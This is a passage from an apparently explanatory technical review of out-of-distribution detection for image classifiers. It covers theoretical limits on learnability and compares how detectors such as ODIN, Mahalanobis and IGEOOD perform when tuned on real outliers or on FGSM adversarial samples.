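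The proof assumes that the detector judges one input at a time and that different inputs often share a score. The second assumption is easy to satisfy when a single number summarises an image. The proof constructs undetectable outliers by rearranging inputs that share a score, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

For example, suppose inputs have two independent features that follow N(0,1), and the score is the logarithm of the density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. Zhang and colleagues move every point onto the diagonal line where the two features are equal, keeping its distance from the centre, so a density-based detector cannot tell these outliers from in-distribution inputs. A developer with a few samples of the outliers would see the line and could catch all of them with no false alarms, since an in-distribution input has zero probability of lying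 exactly on it.

Knowing the outlier distribution does not always help that much. In another example, the outliers follow the original distribution except that points whose features have opposite signs are reflected so that the signs agree. The outliers are then twice as dense as familiar inputs in the half of the plane where the signs agree, and absent from the other half. Even a detector that knows both distributions exactly can catch only 10% of the outliers at 95% TPR.

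The theorem does not establish whether such outliers occur in practice. They lie where in-distribution inputs also lie, but Zhang and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that sources such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap. They would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 source even with infinitely many samples, though they concede that nobody can test this. If the sources do not overlap, the exact in-distribution density is zero at every outlier, and a detector that uses this density needs no outlier samples.

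The density can be hard to estimate well enough to detect outliers. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 have assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error and show how small the error can be. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 possible outliers. If a model wrongly spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the outliers, each of them becomes more likely than any familiar image. The model's average log-likelihood on familiar images barely changes, from −13.8155 to −13.8255, so a developer checking only familiar data could easily miss the mistake. Outlier samples can expose such errors and also indicate what p_out looks like.

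### What a learner can achieve without outliers

Zhang and colleagues give the detector the exact in-distribution density, but a real learner has only a finite training set. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study a learner that receives n labelled in-distribution samples and no outliers. They specify which pairs of in-distribution and outlier distributions are possible, and which rules the learner can choose from. They call detection learnable if, as n grows, a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable with those rules, at a rate that holds for every possible pair.

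Overlap prevents this under mild conditions. If a share α of inputs are outliers, a binary rule's error is

(1 − α) × (share of in-distribution inputs flagged) + α × (share of outliers accepted)

The learner knows neither α nor the outliers, so it must use one rule for all values of α, and that rule's error is linear in α. If inliers follow N(0,1) and outliers follow N(3,1), the lowest possible error is zero at α = 0 (accepting everything), 6.7% at α = 0.5 (using a cutoff of 1.5) and zero at α = 1 (flagging everything). No straight line passes through these three points, so no single rule is optimal for every α.

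Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if two conditions hold. The in-distribution and outlier distributions overlap in at least one possible pair, and the available rules include one that makes no errors on in-distribution inputs and another that makes none on outliers. They also prove that when every pair of distributions is possible, detection is learnable only if all the rules divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar in the same way.

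This standard is demanding because the learner has to approach the lowest error for every α. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs is not designed to do that. Detection can still be useful when the problem is "not learnable". In the Gaussian example, the two-sided rule catches 85% of outliers despite the overlap.

Ruling out overlap is not sufficient either. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for that case under three assumptions:

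- For every input, at least one available rule flags it.
- At least one rule accepts infinitely many inputs.
- The set of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way.

Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet the last condition. Fang and colleagues show that for fully connected networks, given a suitable architecture, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this requirement, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the theorem gives no number of training images that would suffice.

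Their result for a finite number of in-distribution sources is closer to practice, because researchers build detectors for a limited number of datasets. If the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each in-distribution source, a single rule must be nearly the best available both on that source's inputs and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to check this condition for outliers nobody has seen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), by the same researchers, extends the theory to AUROC and again finds that detection is learnable only under special conditions.

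Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the standard by letting the number of samples needed differ from one pair of distributions to another. They also allow the learner to choose any rule at all. Even then, an absence of overlap is not enough, because any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many pairs, including some with outliers in the spaces between the training samples. Further assumptions can make detection learnable:

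| Assumption about the two distributions | Learnable if the sample size may vary | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly one of the densities changes | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region has a limited diameter |
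| No overlap, and a convex in-distribution region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex in-distribution region and an in-distribution density | Yes | No |

The second row covers far-OOD detection. Garov and Chaudhuri propose accepting an input only if no pair consistent with the training data would make it an outlier. If the gap τ is known, this rule accepts every input within τ of a training sample, much like KNN with k = 1. Near-OOD detection is harder to analyse because the distributions may overlap, and Fang and colleagues call its feasibility an open question.

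Applying the far-OOD result requires a value for τ, but in-distribution data alone does not show how far away the outliers are. The result may also require an enormous training set, because in d dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover the in-distribution region by roughly 2^d.

These results concern learners without outlier samples. If the learner has samples of the test outliers, detection becomes ordinary two-class classification, which is learnable with any set of rules of finite VC dimension. Samples from an unrelated source do not remove the impossibility, because if the test outliers can still be anything, such samples are no more informative about them than random numbers, which Garov and Chaudhuri already let the learner use. Substitute samples help only if there is some reason to think they resemble the test outliers in the relevant way.

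### What training with outliers estimates

Many methods go beyond tuning and use outliers to train the network itself. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what several of these methods would estimate with unlimited data and perfect training. The simplest is a binary discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish in-distribution inputs from training outliers. It estimates

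P(in | x) = π p_in(x) / (π p_in(x) + (1 − π) p_out(x))

where π is the share of in-distribution inputs in training. This probability ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, whatever the value of π. The result assumes that both distributions have densities and that training outliers can occur anywhere in the input space. The ranking is the best possible if the test outliers follow the same distribution as the training outliers, but the theorem guarantees nothing for other outliers.

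Detecting outliers from in-distribution density alone amounts to assuming that they are spread evenly over the whole input space. If p_out is the same everywhere, the likelihood ratio ranks inputs exactly as p_in does, so flagging low-density inputs is the best test. For images, outliers spread this way are random pixels. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from such noise. Its AUROC was 100% on noise but averaged 45.9% on seven other outlier sets, slightly worse than guessing.

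Outlier Exposure, a method that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a classifier to give all K classes equal probability when it sees an outlier. In the ideal case its top probability is

score(x) = P(in | x) × (c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

where c(x) is the highest class probability if x is in-distribution. This differs from the likelihood ratio because it also depends on how clearly the input belongs to one class. With ten classes, an image that is 90% likely to be familiar but evenly split between two classes scores 0.46. An image that is only 50% likely to be familiar but clearly belongs to one class scores 0.55.

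Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a perfect classifier gives each country equal probability for a photograph of that side. If the training outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give equal probabilities for them too. The score then cannot separate the chips from the half of the familiar photographs that show the common side, although a binary discriminator could do so easily.

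Class information can still help when the test outliers differ from the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection, as training outliers, then measured average FPR95 on seven other outlier sets. The average was 53.0% for an ordinary classifier and 23.5% for a separate discriminator. Training the discriminator together with a classifier reduced it to 19.6%, and multiplying the discriminator's output by the classifier's top probability reduced it further to 16.0%. Outlier Exposure reached 15.2%.

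The choice of training outliers still mattered. A jointly trained discriminator that learned from images of house numbers detected every house number in the test but missed 73% of outliers from other sources. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product of the discriminator's output and the classifier's top probability as the safest score when the test outliers are unknown.

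## Tuning with a few real outliers

Tuning is most likely to work when the developer already has images from the same source as the outliers the detector will face. Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector under this condition, and Gomes and colleagues later used much the same procedure for IGEOOD.

### The same-source protocol

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with scene photographs from a collection called LSUN as the outliers, the procedure runs as follows:

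1. Compute the class means and the covariance at each layer from the CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 LSUN images as a validation set.
3. For each of 11 sizes of image shift, from ε = 0 to ε = 0.2, fit the layer weights to this set by logistic regression.
4. Compare the results by nested cross-validation within the validation set, and keep the best ε and its weights.
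5. Test on other images from the same two datasets.
6. For the next outlier dataset, discard ε and the weights and return to step 2.

Nested cross-validation splits the validation images twice. The outer split holds some images back for evaluation, and the inner split divides the rest to choose the settings, so no image is used both to choose a setting and to evaluate it.

Lee and colleagues trained six networks (a DenseNet and a ResNet on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and tested each against three outlier datasets. Step 6 therefore produced 18 detectors, one for each pair of network and outlier dataset. Averaged over the 18 pairs, TNR at 95% TPR was 48.1% for the top softmax probability, 72.0% for ODIN and 94.7% for the Mahalanobis detector. The lowest Mahalanobis result was 82.5%, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN. A detector with five or six settings can hardly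 memorise 2,000 images, so these are probably sound estimates for the pairs tested.

The same paper objects to ODIN's tuning on outliers, calling it "often impossible" because nobody knows the outliers in advance. Yet its main comparisons with ODIN tune both detectors this way. To address the objection, the paper also reports a second set of results tuned on adversarial samples, which the next section covers.

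### How ODIN's settings were chosen

The practice began with ODIN, whose settings Liang and colleagues also chose afresh for each outlier dataset. Hsu and colleagues' paper *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out the consequence, which is that the original method ends up with as many values of ε as the benchmark has outlier datasets. The values for a DenseNet were:

| Outliers | ε, trained on CIFAR-10 | ε, trained on CIFAR-100 |
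|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.0014 | 0.0020 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0020 |
| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0024 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |

(For cropped TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10, the paper's main text gives 0.0012 instead of 0.0014.) The best temperature was 1,000, except for the two kinds of noise with the CIFAR-100 network, where it was 1.

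The two LSUN rows use the same collection of photographs and differ only in whether Liang and colleagues cut a small patch out of each photograph or shrank the whole of it. The tuned image shift for the patches was zero with the CIFAR-10 network, but with the CIFAR-100 network it was twice the shift for the shrunken photographs. A patch shows less of the scene, so the content differs too, but the tuning clearly responds to how the images were prepared.

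Same-source tuning also has limits when the underlying score carries little information. Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as outliers. These outliers closely resemble the training data. Their maximum mean discrepancy from it, a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of images, was 0.057, compared with 0.40 for cropped TinyImageNet. ODIN raised a DenseNet's TNR from 27.1% to 77.3% on cropped TinyImageNet, but only from 15.9% to 18.9% on the 20 left-out classes, even though the settings were chosen for those classes.

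### IGEOOD+: measuring the distance to the outliers as well

Logistic regression uses the outliers only to decide how much each layer should count. IGEOOD+, the extended version of IGEOOD, also uses them to describe what outliers look like inside the network. At each layer ℓ, it computes the average μ′ and standard deviation σ′ of every feature over the sample of outliers. A new input then gets two scores per layer: FR_ℓ, its distance to the nearest training class, and FR′_ℓ, its distance to the outliers. The full score is

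FR(x) = α₀FR₀ + Σ_ℓ (α_ℓ FR_ℓ + α′_ℓ FR′_ℓ)

and logistic regression sets all the weights, including the new α′_ℓ.

The outliers may be more or less spread out than the training data, so the second distance needs the general formula for two Gaussians with different standard deviations. For a single feature with value f it can be written as

ρ′ = 2√2 · artanh √( [(f − μ′)² + 2(σ − σ′)²] / [(f − μ′)² + 2(σ + σ′)²] )

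where σ is the standard deviation of the training data around its class means. When σ = σ′, this reduces to the arcsinh formula that IGEOOD uses for the training classes. When they differ, the distance stays above zero even for an input exactly at the outliers' average, since IGEOOD+ treats each input as a small Gaussian with the spread of the training data.

The earlier one-feature example shows what the second distance adds. Familiar inputs follow N(0,1), and the outliers used for tuning follow N(3,1). For simplicity, suppose the detector's score is the distance to the outliers minus the distance to the training data, so a high score means a familiar input.

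| Input | Distance to training data | Distance to outliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0 | −2.6 |
| −3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

A detector based on the first distance alone treats 3 and −3 alike and would flag both. With the difference, the threshold for 95% acceptance is about −0.3, so the detector flags 3 and accepts −3. IGEOOD+ can thus learn which side the outliers lie on, which helps it detect outliers there but risks missing any on the other side.

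It also learns far more than a few settings from the outliers. The five ResNet layers have 64, 64, 128, 256 and 512 features after averaging over image positions, so the method must estimate 1,024 means and 1,024 standard deviations from the outlier sample, as well as the weights.

Gomes and colleagues gave both versions access to real outliers and compared them on four outlier datasets per network: iSUN, LSUN, TinyImageNet and house numbers, with CIFAR-10 replacing house numbers for the networks trained on house numbers. The last column gives IGEOOD+'s average in the paper's main white-box benchmark, which uses a wider range of outliers, including textures and photographs of letters and places.

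| Network and training set | IGEOOD, four datasets | IGEOOD+, four datasets | IGEOOD+, main benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 92.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 99.7% | 90.2% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 92.35% | 99.8% | 86.4% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 99.2% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, IGEOOD missed about one outlier in 13 and IGEOOD+ about one in 440. Both had outliers to tune on, so the difference comes from IGEOOD+ using them more fully. In the main benchmark, the same network averaged 86.4% with a standard deviation of 23 points across outlier datasets, so some datasets remained hard even for a detector tuned on 1,000 examples.

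### What a TNR of 99.8% measures

Tuning on samples of the test outliers turns detection into two-class classification, for example between CIFAR-100 and LSUN. A TNR of 99.8% is therefore good evidence that the network's features contain enough information to separate these two datasets, and that 1,000 outliers are enough to learn how. It is weak evidence about how well the detector would handle a third kind of image, because the classifier can use any consistent difference between the two datasets, including differences in cropping, resizing or compression that are unrelated to what the photographs show.

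The figure also averages over four detectors, each with its own weights and outlier statistics and each used on only one of the four outlier datasets. Someone deploying the system would have to choose one detector before seeing the inputs, or run all four and flag an input if any of them flags it. Running all four could raise the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake from 5% to as much as 20%. Raising each detector's acceptance rate for familiar inputs to 98.75% would bring that share back to 5% or less, but more outliers would be missed.

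Testing on a held-out third dataset would show how much of the 99.8% carries over to other outliers. The discriminator that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on house numbers suggests that the drop can be large, but it was a whole network, and a detector with six weights has less capacity to specialise. IGEOOD+, with its 2,048 outlier statistics, falls between the two.

### When the likely outliers are known

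Some developers do know what kind of outliers to expect. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) discusses manufacturing, where a camera inspects screws or bottles and the outliers are defective ones. Images of such defects are not widely available, but a manufacturer may have a few. If new defects resemble the old ones, tuning on the old ones is sensible, and a same-source test is the right way to estimate how many new ones the detector will catch.

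This is a fair reply, so the protocol is not wrong in itself, but it tests something narrower than whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs. The result is useful only if the known source accounts for most of the outliers that matter and the sample represents that source. The second condition can fail without anyone realising, because a collection of past outliers contains only those that somebody noticed. If people mostly notice the obvious ones, a detector tuned and tested on the collection will look better than it is.

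A developer can run a detector tuned on the known outliers alongside one that needs no outliers, and flag any input that either detector flags. The second detector gives some protection against kinds of outliers that the sample leaves out. If each detector accepts 97.5% of familiar inputs, the two together flag at most 5% of them by mistake.

### Tuning a few settings and training on outliers

Tuning a detector on outliers leaves the network unchanged, and even IGEOOD+ only measures features that the network already computes. Outlier Exposure changes the network's weights so that it learns features that separate familiar images from outliers, which requires control over training. It typically uses tens of thousands of varied images from the internet, chosen because they are plentiful and presumably unfamiliar, and kept separate from the test outliers. The developer therefore has many more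 outliers than under the same-source protocol but knows less about the ones in the test. Gomes and colleagues exclude such methods from their comparison because these methods retrain or modify the network. Mixing them with methods that leave the network unchanged would indeed make it hard to judge either the scores or the tuning samples.

### How few outliers are enough

Liang and colleagues varied the number of outliers used to tune ODIN from 200 to 2,000 and tested on 8,000 others from the same dataset. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate tended to settle once the tuning set had more than about 1,000 images.

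ODIN has only two settings to tune, but its search compares 210 combinations of them, and each comparison is noisy. If a combination's true TNR is 90%, an estimate from 20 outliers has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. With 200 outliers the standard error is 2.1 points, and with 1,000 it is just under 1. Testing all the combinations on the same images removes part of this noise, since a hard image is often hard for all of them. Still, with a small sample, the winning combination may have scored best by luck. A wrong choice matters little when several combinations perform about equally well.

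The outlier statistics in IGEOOD+ behave differently because each is a simple average. The error in a feature's average is about 3% of that feature's standard deviation with 1,000 outliers and about 32% with ten. Ten typical images would give a rough idea of where the outliers lie.

Liznerski and colleagues used far fewer outliers, sometimes only one, but they trained networks instead of tuning settings. Their task was anomaly detection, in which the familiar data has no class labels. In the standard test, one class such as "airplane" is familiar and all the other classes in the dataset are anomalies. For CIFAR-10, the training outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images with the CIFAR images removed. For 30 classes of ImageNet, they came from ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000. These are other-source outliers, so the results reflect some ability to generalise.

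They compared two ways of training. The first is an ordinary classifier that learns to separate the familiar class from the outliers. The second, hypersphere classification or HSC, maps each image to a point φ(x) and sets

P(familiar) = exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)

Training pulls familiar images towards the origin and pushes outliers away from it. An image counts as familiar only if it lands near the origin, whereas the ordinary classifier accepts everything on one side of a boundary, however far from it.

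The ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 97.7% on the 30 ImageNet classes with all the outliers, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier method without outliers. About 256 random outliers were enough to outperform that method. This is surprising because 256 pictures can show only a small fraction of the things that are not, say, an airplane. A deep network can apparently learn from a few hundred examples how one class of photographs differs from photographs in general.

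HSC did better than the ordinary classifier with very few outliers, but the classifier overtook it at about 8 on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet and on a dataset of bird species. This fits the idea that a compact familiar region protects against an unrepresentative sample of outliers.

With only one outlier, performance depends heavily on which one it is. Liznerski and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the best and the worst single image for each class. For ten ImageNet classes, the best images gave HSC an average AUROC of 79.3% and the ordinary classifier 75.5%, while the worst gave the classifier 26.3%. On CIFAR-10, HSC ranged from 43.3% with the worst images to 77.7% with the best. A single bad example can make a detector considerably worse than guessing. The search picked images by their results on the test anomalies, so a developer should not expect one outlier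 to reach 79.3% in practice. For HSC, the best single image worked about as well as 32 random ones.

The worst outlier images for training often had colours similar to the familiar class. Earlier work had found outliers close to the familiar data especially useful, but Liznerski and colleagues suggest that this may not hold when there are only a few outliers.

Two of their other experiments suggest that OOD detection may need more than 256 outliers. One reversed the test by treating all classes but one as familiar and the remaining class as the anomaly. Both methods then needed more outliers to perform well. This version is closer to the usual OOD setting because a classifier's training data also spans many classes, although an OOD detector has the advantage of class labels.

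The other experiment used photographs of manufactured objects for training and random ImageNet pictures as the outliers. The number of outliers made almost no difference. With the full collection, HSC reached an AUROC of about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while the best existing method for this dataset scored around 99%. Pictures of cats and trucks are of very little use for teaching a network to detect defects such as scratches on screws.

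Liznerski and colleagues tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, without further training on familiar or outlier images. CLIP can measure how well an image matches a phrase, so they compared each test image with "a photo of a" followed by the familiar class, and with "a photo of something". The AUROC was 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on the 30 ImageNet classes, higher than for any of the networks trained from scratch with outliers. However, CLIP's original training data may well have included pictures similar to the test anomalies. On handwritten digits, the AUROC was only 59.0%, but training CLIP further on familiar digits, with handwritten letters as the outliers, raised it to 96.0%.

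## Tuning with adversarial samples only

A developer without outliers can make negative samples from the training data. Lee and colleagues did this by altering in-distribution images so that the classifier misclassified many of them, then tuning the Mahalanobis detector to separate the altered images from the originals. For most of their test pairs, this worked almost as well as tuning on real outliers. For one of their six networks, however, TNR was 20 to 50 percentage points lower than with real outliers.

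### The fast gradient sign method

The usual way to alter the images is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015:

x_adv = x + η · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss, normally −log of the probability the classifier gives to y. The gradient shows which way to move each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same amount η.

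For small η, the loss rises by about η times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the gradient's average absolute value is 0.005 and η is 0.2, the loss rises by about 3, which divides the probability of the correct class by about 20. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

The FGSM formula resembles ODIN's image shift, but it lowers the probability of the correct class instead of raising that of the predicted class. The developer applies FGSM only before the test, to images with known labels.

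The FGSM copies replace the outliers in the logistic regression that sets the Mahalanobis detector's layer weights. Each network therefore has one detector for all outlier datasets instead of one for each. The copies show the same objects as the originals, so the regression can learn only how the altered pixels affect the scores at each layer, and nothing about unfamiliar content.

### The case for adversarial samples

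Tuning with adversarial samples needs only the training data and the model's gradient. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses adversarial samples to tune every detector in its comparison that needs tuning, on the grounds that this gives "more realistic estimations". That is a good reason to use them in a benchmark, since a developer without outliers could follow the same procedure, but it does not imply that the resulting detector is any better.

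Mondal and colleagues hypothesize that tuning with adversarial samples can find useful settings because adversarial changes move images into regions where training data is sparse, which is also where outliers lie. They use adversarial tuning as a baseline for their own method.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial samples differently, as altered in-distribution data that do not come from a completely different distribution. The two descriptions are compatible, because an altered photograph of a ship may be very improbable as a pattern of pixels and still show a ship. The usefulness of such samples for tuning depends on whether the network's layers respond to them as they would to real outliers.

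### A hidden setting: the size of the change

Adversarial tuning removes the need to choose an outlier dataset, but someone has to choose η. Gomes and colleagues report the average change they used and how it affected the classifiers:

| Network and training set | Average change | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 95.2% | 19.5% |
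| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.20 | 77.6% | 4.5% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 0.32 | 95.2% | 54.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 93.5% | 23.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.20 | 77.1% | 12.5% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.25 | 96.6% | 50.0% |

Lee and colleagues used nearly the same sizes, with similar effects. Neither table gives the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.21 is a fifth of the range and easily visible. If the images were normalised, which for CIFAR-10 means dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.25, the change is closer to a twentieth of the range.

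The networks trained on house numbers still classify at least half of the altered images correctly. If those images stayed in the tuning set, the regression learned to flag many inputs that the networks classify correctly.

Lorenz and colleagues used a perturbation size of 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR images and half that for ImageNet. Mondal and colleagues tried 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. They note that researchers often pick the size by hand, and propose choosing it systematically by tuning the detector at each size, testing it on fresh samples of that size, and keeping the size that gives the best result. This avoids using test outliers, but it may favour the size whose samples are easiest to detect, and those may not be the samples that most resemble real outliers.

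### Real outliers and adversarial samples compared

Lee and colleagues tested the same networks and outlier datasets with both kinds of tuning. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's TNR at 95% TPR, first after tuning on real, same-source outliers and then after tuning on FGSM samples. For the networks trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 replaces SVHN as an outlier dataset.

| Network and training set | House numbers or CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
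|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% → 89.6% | 95.0% → 94.9% | 97.2% → 97.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5% → 62.2% | 86.6% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.8% → 97.5% | 99.9% → 99.9% | 100% → 100% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% → 75.8% | 97.1% → 95.5% | 98.9% → 98.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% → 41.9% | 90.9% → 70.3% | 90.9% → 56.6% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 98.4% → 94.1% | 99.9% → 99.2% | 99.9% → 99.9% |

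Average TNR falls from 94.7% to 86.2%, but the losses are very uneven. In 13 of the 18 pairs, TNR changes by less than five points. The other five pairs each lose at least 20 points and account for 95% of the total loss. They are the three pairs for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and two others with house numbers as the outliers.

Lee and colleagues' claim that the detector maintains its performance when tuned without outliers holds for most of the table but not for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. A developer without outliers would also have no way of telling whether the detector had maintained its performance on their network.

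In two pairs, tuning with adversarial samples did slightly better than tuning with real outliers. This is possible because logistic regression fits the labels of the whole tuning set and does not directly maximise TNR at 95% TPR. Differences of less than a point could also be due to chance.

The simplest version of the Mahalanobis detector, which needs no negative samples, had a TNR of 54.5% for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the outliers. Tuning on FGSM samples improved on this by about half as much as tuning on real outliers did. The final features alone reached 92.3% with an image shift tuned on house numbers, so the detector could have done much better, and adversarial tuning evidently produced poor settings.

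ODIN depends more on real outliers than the Mahalanobis detector does. When ODIN was tuned on adversarial samples instead, its average TNR fell from 72.0% to 60.9%, compared with 48.1% for the top softmax probability. ODIN kept about half of its advantage over that baseline, while the Mahalanobis detector kept about four-fifths.

With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the outliers, ODIN's TNR fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the untuned baseline's 20.3%. The baseline is ODIN with T = 1 and no image shift, and Lee and colleagues tried both values. Tuning could therefore have selected the baseline, but other settings separated the FGSM samples better and then did worse on house numbers.

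With the DenseNet trained on SVHN, ODIN tuned on adversarial samples matches the baseline exactly on all three outlier datasets. The tuning apparently resulted in T = 1 and no image shift, which makes ODIN identical to the baseline.

### Comparison with ODIN tuned on real outliers

Lee and colleagues remark that their detector, tuned on adversarial samples, outperforms ODIN even when ODIN is tuned on real outliers. The margin is often wide. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and LSUN as the outliers, for example, the TNRs are 91.4% and 41.2%. The three exceptions mentioned earlier, all with house numbers as the outliers, are these:

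| Network and training set | Mahalanobis, adversarial samples | ODIN, real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.2% | 70.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 41.9% | 62.7% |

The remark fails in three of the four pairs that use house numbers as outliers. By AUROC, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with LSUN as the outliers is a fourth exception, where the Mahalanobis detector scores 82.3% and ODIN scores 85.6%.

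The remark is still good evidence for white-box access, since reading more layers usually outweighed the lack of real outliers. It is weaker evidence for adversarial tuning, because the two detectors differ in more than their tuning samples.

### The same samples with a different detector

The large losses on CIFAR-100 are not an inevitable result of using FGSM samples. Gomes and colleagues tested IGEOOD and IGEOOD+ on their own ResNet of the same design, and compared the results with those that Lee and colleagues had published. Each cell again gives TNR after tuning on real outliers, then on adversarial samples:

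| Outliers, ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | IGEOOD | IGEOOD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.9% → 41.9% | 91.6% → 75.2% | 99.7% → 78.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9% → 70.3% | 90.1% → 86.2% | 99.6% → 90.1% |
| LSUN | 90.9% → 56.6% | 94.3% → 88.6% | 100% → 93.9% |

IGEOOD loses much less performance than the Mahalanobis detector. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its score on house numbers falls only from 98.8% to 98.2%. One possible reason is that its distance grows slowly for extreme feature values, so a few features that react strongly to FGSM have less influence on the weights. Nobody has tested this explanation, and part of the difference could also come from the networks being trained separately.

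IGEOOD+ loses more than IGEOOD on all three datasets but still scores higher. One would expect the larger loss because IGEOOD+ also estimates the average and spread of the negative samples, and after adversarial tuning those statistics describe altered training images instead of outliers. Results are worse on a wider range of outliers, where IGEOOD averages 65.1% for this network and training set.

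### Transfer from FGSM to other attacks

An attack here is any method for making adversarial samples. Lee and colleagues tested whether a detector tuned on FGSM samples would recognise samples from three other attacks. They fitted the detector on 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the rest. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC across the six networks.

| Attack | How it alters an image | Tuned on the same attack | Tuned on FGSM |
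|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step along the sign of the gradient | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| BIM | Many smaller FGSM steps | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| CW | An optimised change that is as small as possible | 91.9% | 90.4% |
| DeepFool | A short move across the nearest class boundary | 88.1% | 80.8% |

Tuning on FGSM transfers well to BIM and CW but less reliably to DeepFool. In the worst case, a ResNet trained on SVHN, the AUROC on DeepFool samples fell from 95.7% to 72.2%.

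Another detector in the same experiment transferred far worse. It combines the top softmax probability with a kernel density, which measures how closely training images of the same class surround the input. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on BIM samples was 96.8% after tuning on BIM but 3.1% after tuning on FGSM. An AUROC of 3.1% means the detector almost always rated a BIM sample as less anomalous than a normal image.

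A likely explanation is that a single step leaves the classifier uncertain, while repeated steps push the image deep into a wrong class and make the classifier confident. Results from Lorenz and colleagues fit this. They altered CIFAR-100 images with FGSM and with PGD, a close relative of BIM, using the same maximum change per pixel for both. The top softmax probability had an AUROC of 85% on the FGSM samples and 27% on the PGD samples, while their version of the Mahalanobis detector had 51% on FGSM and 84% on PGD.

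The choice of attack can therefore matter as much as the size of the change. A detector tuned on FGSM would learn that low confidence indicates a negative sample, while one tuned on PGD would learn that high confidence does. Transfer between attacks is also a weaker test than transfer to natural outliers, because all four attacks start from familiar images and use the same classifier to alter them.

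### Do adversarial samples resemble outliers inside the network?

The scores from each layer show how adversarial tuning can succeed or fail. Suppose a detector combines scores from two layers. For familiar images, the two scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. FGSM lowers the average score by 4 at the early layer and by 1 at the late layer, without changing the spread. The best weighting for detecting FGSM samples then gives the early layer four times the weight of the late layer.

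The table shows how those weights would perform on two kinds of real outlier at 95% TPR, compared with equal weights and with the best possible weights for each kind.

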